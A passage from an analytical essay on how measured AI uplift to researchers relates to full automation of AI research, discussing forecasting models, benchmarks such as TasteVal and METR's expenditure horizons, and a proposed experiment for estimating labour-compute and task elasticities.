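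The AI Futures Project's full model deals with this by assuming a structure for coding work. One part of the model combines human and AI labour to calculate the uplift at each level of capability. Today's uplift and its growth rate set two of that part's three free parameters, and an assumption about how the difficulty of coding tasks is distributed sets the third. The model then implies full automation at a median uplift of 32.

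In this model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. The forecasters chose a curve that would level off above 100%, so that AI eventually does every task. If it levelled off at exactly 100%, some important tasks would always remain for people, which they consider unrealistic. They may be right, but the uplift data do not show it, because curves that level off slightly above and slightly below 100% could both fit all the assisted work done so far, and only the first would ever produce an Automated Coder.

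Assumptions about the assisted period also change the forecast dates. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it predicted smaller research speedups before full automation. Almost a year later, the 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report was well above the model's prediction. Even their most aggressive August forecast had put its probability below 4%. They then kept only the simulated histories that matched the new figure, which moved the forecast date for automation earlier. But all of those histories still assume the same route from partial to full automation.

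Forethought's best-known models don't cover the transition from AI assisting researchers to AI replacing them. As Tadepalli notes, Eth and Davidson's 2025 paper and Davidson and Houlden's simulation both start from full automation, so present-day uplift could affect only a separate forecast of when full automation will arrive.

Davidson has since worked with other economists on a model in which automation spreads task by task. Models of this kind can give surprisingly low thresholds for explosive growth. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold at 13% of tasks, but this assumes an elasticity of 1 between tasks, which rules out bottlenecks in the work that people still do. With bottlenecks, according to the column, AI-driven growth would fade unless new tasks were automated quickly enough.

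*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by Forethought, adds another quantity that uplift figures lack, the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes. Growth towards infinity in finite time requires this interval to shrink rapidly towards zero. People who review each round of work would put a lower limit on the interval, however productive AI made them. Their measured uplift does not indicate how short the interval would become if they stopped reviewing.

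## What measures AI working alone, and what experiment would link the two?

Several groups now directly measure what AI can do in a person's place by giving AI systems and skilled people the same work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this for one part of research, choosing experiments and interpreting their results.

### Choosing experiments

TasteVal has eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. Either an AI model or a human expert decides which experiments to run and describes them in words. A separate AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the results. A run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments.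 The best expert attempt on each problem became the baseline.

Jaffe and Sherburn measure how much chip time good choices save. If a model needs 20 hours to reach the score that the expert reached in 40, its compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 has a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it matches the expert's final score in about 17 hours. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. On these problems, AI therefore easily meets Cunningham and colleagues' definition of automatable research, which requires equal results at equal cost.

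Because the coding agent and the chip stay the same, the multiplier measures AI's efficiency at one research task, designing experiments. It can't show how well AI replaces a whole researcher, and AI wrote the experts' code. But separating design from coding doesn't seem to have distorted the AI scores. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did both and 0.84 when it designed experiments for a second copy of itself to code.

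The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, or once for every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is growth of about 15% per point. The multiplier acts like extra compute for experiments, so with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 for compute, total research effort would rise by only about 7% per point, before counting any gain in AI labour. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, research effort must rise by about 15% per point for a self-sustaining acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, the probability that better experimental choices alone could sustain an explosion in AI progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, because their problems use one chip and have quick, reliable scoring.

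Models' final scores have improved much more slowly than their multipliers. Relative to the experts' scores, these scores have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models also benefit from knowing how each problem is scored. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four problems, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few for a statistically significant result, and the experts had worked only with the scoring visible, so the lower figure is unfair to the AI.

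Models were worse than experts at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. None of 540 AI submissions and none of the experts' submissions contained a component new to the literature, so the benchmark does not show whether people are better at inventing methods.

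### Work with and without a checkable answer

METR's November 2026 report covers a wider range of work. Kinniment and colleagues found time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. These figures come from AI working alone, so they bear on the automated share, α, though they are better evidence of its growth than of its level. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, an error of that size would put the automated share on Tadepalli's curve anywhere from 64% to 96%.

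METR also tested tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's results vary just as much by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). The 46% rate, just under half, implies a time horizon of a few hours at most on the research tasks, far below METR's 27 hours. The two organisations may have tested different models, but the gap is a reason to doubt Tadepalli's assumption that AI can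 do every task shorter than its horizon.

Epoch AI used a stricter standard in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). It gave recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results against what it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task, so the automated share of this work is zero by that measure, even if a person could save time by starting from the AI's version.

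To turn such results into an α for research as a whole, modellers need to know how much of each kind of work researchers do. Anthropic's catalogue of 378 research categories is the closest thing to a complete list. But a rating of how far Anthropic has automated each category describes current practice, whereas α is the share of work that AI could do. Cunningham and colleagues note that the two can differ if a company is slow to adopt AI. Chan and colleagues (2026) propose further metrics for companies to track, including how researchers divide their time and how much of the research budget goes to machines rather than people.

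### What the same money buys

AI often does well with a small budget and then stops improving, so how it compares with people depends on the budget. In a July note, METR (2026) proposed measuring the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a person would improve a result by the same amount. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. METR estimated that a 1% speedup takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI's estimates of the work behind each record. Six models then worked alone, starting from a record set in March 2026, each with up to $10,000 for AI use and chips. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared on retesting. Opus 4.8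 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, giving them expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. By comparison, people had put an estimated $250,000 of labour into the contest.

These horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If a 1% gain cost people $1,000, the horizons would be only $120 and $160, and if it cost them $10,000, the horizons would be $14,400 and $9,400. The results also omit Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, which The Decoder points out came out later.

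An expenditure curve is evidence about the same-task elasticity, because it shows whether AI keeps replacing people at a constant rate as a laboratory uses more of it. Suppose an agent finds a 1.2% speedup for $1,000 and then nothing more, while people gain 1% for every $2,500. With a budget of $1,000, the agent achieves three times as much as people would. At $3,000 they achieve the same amount, and at $30,000 the agent achieves a tenth as much. A modeller who tested only the $1,000 budget and assumed a constant rate would overestimate the agent's speedup at $30,000 by a factor of 30.

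Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR explain this pattern with an apple-picking model (2026). An AI agent is like a robot that cheaply picks every apple up to a certain height, leaving none for a second robot with the same reach. Iyer's *Does AI speed up research?* quotes their estimate that in March 2026 agents could find improvements worth about a week of professional labour. Running an agent twice would not yield two weeks' worth.

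In this model, an agent does worse relative to a person when other agents have already worked on the problem, because earlier robots have stripped the lower branches, which are the only ones a robot can reach. Past work by people doesn't change the comparison, because people pick at every height and leave the same proportion of apples within the robot's reach. A fair test of AI therefore needs a problem that other agents haven't worked on.

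The model also gives a reason to doubt forecasts that count each copy of an AI as another researcher. If every copy has the same reach, a thousand of them soon make all the progress they can on a problem, and then need a new problem or a better AI model. Tadepalli treats the robot's reach as equivalent to the automated share, but objects that the model assumes unlimited AI labour and so leaves out efficiency. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that agents mostly either do a task more cheaply than people or cannot do it at all. If so, extending AI's reach matters more than making AI cheaper.

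The limit is less sharp for newer models. In the speedrun, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept finding improvements as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, though each doubling of the budget added only about the same small gain. In TasteVal, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still improved after 30 hours of chip time, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

### Three conditions at two levels of compute

Neither TasteVal nor the speedrun study assigned a group of people to work with AI throughout, so neither connects researcher uplift to replacement. The curve for people assisted by AI in METR's July note is hypothetical. METR says an experiment to measure the real curve would be very informative but difficult to organise.

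Such an experiment could randomly assign research projects to a person alone, a person with AI, or AI alone. Each condition would have the same labour budget, covering both pay and AI use. Compute for experiments would come from a separate budget, and half the projects in each condition would get ten times as much of it as the other half. Keeping the budgets separate matters because experiments made up 70% to 90% of the agents' costs in most of METR's speedrun runs.

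| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Person with AI ÷ person alone | Augmentation: researcher uplift at equal cost |
| AI alone ÷ person alone | Replacement: AI's output per dollar relative to a person's |
| AI alone ÷ person with AI | Whether keeping a person is worth the pay |
| AI does one stage, another stage, or both | Task elasticity |
| Two labour conditions at both levels of compute | Labour-compute elasticity |

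One could estimate the automated share as the fraction of projects on which AI alone does at least as well as the person alone, weighting each project by the hours people spend on that kind of work.

Suppose a person with AI supplies twice as much effective labour as a person alone, and AI alone supplies four times as much. The next table shows what the study would find if the labour-compute elasticity were 0.5 and compute had a weight of one half in the CES function.

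| Condition | Output with 1 unit of compute | Output with 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 1 | 1.82 |
| Person with AI | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| AI alone | 1.60 | 5.71 |

As in the earlier example of doubled labour, the measured uplift rises when compute is plentiful, from 1.33 to 1.83. The advantage of AI alone over a person alone rises more, from 1.60 to 3.14. An uplift measured at a company with plenty of compute would therefore overstate the uplift at a company with little.

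The experimenters could work out the elasticity from three gains, all relative to a person alone with one unit of compute. G_L is the gain from changing who does the work, G_K is the gain from adding compute, and G_LK is the gain from doing both. Under a CES function,

G_L^ρ + G_K^ρ = G_LK^ρ + 1

With gains of 1.60, 1.82 and 5.71, the solution is ρ = −1, an elasticity of 0.5. (ρ = 0 always satisfies the equation, so the experimenters need the other solution. If there is no other, the elasticity is 1.) The equation doesn't contain the weight of compute or the amount of labour that AI adds. A trial with fixed compute can't reveal the elasticity because those two quantities are unknown.

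The row for a person with AI gives a second estimate, which is also 0.5 in this example. If the two estimates differed in a real study, that would be evidence against Whitfill and Wu's assumption that AI labour combines with compute as human labour does. Modellers then couldn't use even a perfect estimate of the elasticity from assisted work to model replacement.

The same equation works for the task elasticity. The experimenters would let AI take over coding on some projects, experimental design on others, and both on the rest. Suppose each change raises output at its stage tenfold, the stages have equal weight, and effort at each stage is otherwise fixed. If the task elasticity is 0.5, either change alone raises research output 1.82-fold, and both together raise it tenfold. If people can move their time between stages, the exponent in the equation becomes σ − 1 instead of ρ. TasteVal, which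 uses a separate coding agent, shows that experimenters can divide a project this way.

The higher level of compute should be about what a laboratory normally provides, and the lower level a tenth of that. Replacement would greatly increase the labour available per chip, and cutting compute imitates this cheaply. Evidence from normal conditions can't settle what happens when labour per chip is that high. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic as finding no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that the roughly doubled pace rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but thinks such bottlenecks could still appear later.

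Jaffe and Sherburn ran a small test of how far AI labour can substitute for compute. They made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, which raised its compute multiplier by a factor of 1.38 and its total cost by 53%. The confidence interval for that factor, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no effect.

### Cost, refusal and scoring

At TasteVal's cost of $9,123 per expert run, a study with eight projects, four attempts per project in each of the six combinations of condition and compute, and equal spending on AI would cost about $1.75 million. Adding projects would reduce uncertainty more than adding attempts, because most of the uncertainty in TasteVal comes from differences between problems. The upper end of Opus 5.5's confidence interval is almost four times the lower end. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of projects, a study with 32 projects would reduce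 that ratio to about two and cost $7 million. Realistic projects could cost far more, since METR notes that testing a new training method for the largest models may take millions of dollars of compute.

Matching costs would give the AI an expert's $9,123, enough for 32 runs of Opus 5.5. If the apple-picking model is right, repeating the same attempt would waste most of that money, so the AI should be free to choose between thinking longer, running several copies and checking its results. In another note, METR (2026) suggests that a single score is adequate where extra spending barely changes the result, but that evaluators need to account for spending where returns are high. Recording progress at several budgets would show which case applies.

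Many people would refuse to work without AI, as Becker and colleagues found with programmers. TasteVal's experts accepted a narrower restriction, choosing and interpreting experiments themselves while AI did the coding. In the pilot that compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, METR avoided the problem by giving everyone a model. On most projects, the larger study could likewise use people with an older model as the baseline, instead of people without AI. The equation for the labour-compute elasticity would still work, because it requires only two conditions that supply different amounts of labour. A small, well-paid unaided group would then be enough to estimate uplift over having no AI. Its members might be out of practice at working without AI, which would make the uplift look too large.

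Scoring is harder, partly because the equation requires a scale on which twice the number means twice the research, and a grade out of 100 isn't such a scale. The choice of scale also matters a lot. The same TasteVal runs give a doubling time of 3 months for the compute multiplier and 14.6 months for final scores. One option is to value each result at what unaided people would have spent to get it, as METR did for the speedrun.

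The experimenters would also need to discard false gains. METR reran every claimed improvement more than 40 times, but the contest's maintainer would still have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rejected changes worked only because they overfit the contest's target. Human graders should not know which condition produced a result, and AI graders may be a poor substitute, since models did worse than people at scoring arguments in METR's tests. For research without a clear score, graders might have to wait months to see whether other researchers build on it.

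A study inside an AI company would be more realistic, but the company might not let anyone publish it. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to remove confidential information that could help other developers. The equation for the elasticities uses only ratios, so a company could release the ratios without revealing its projects or how much compute it has.

### A cheaper version

Some of the missing data exist inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish three kinds of figures: how fast their algorithms become more efficient, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI, and how much AI contributes to research, such as its share of technical advances. The efficiency figures would help most with Tadepalli's model, because published estimates differ by a factor of ten. The spending figures would give the spending share in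 Cunningham and colleagues' formula. AI's share of technical advances would be harder to use unless companies also recorded whether a person had directed or checked each advance.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest surveying research managers, who already decide how to divide money between staff and compute. A survey could ask how a team's output would change with a tenth of its compute, with AI agents in place of the staff, and with both changes at once. In the example above, with an elasticity of 0.5, the correct answers would be 0.55, 3.14 and 0.88 times the current output. If a manager gave the same first two answers but answered 1.73 to the last question, the implied elasticity would be 1. The result therefore depends on the answer about both changes at once, which is the situation managers have the least experience with.

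Surveys of this kind have a poor record. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that a staff survey on the use of AI provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that answers to similar surveys had been poorly calibrated. A company could check its managers' answers by having them predict the results of a few real projects with reduced compute before anyone runs them.
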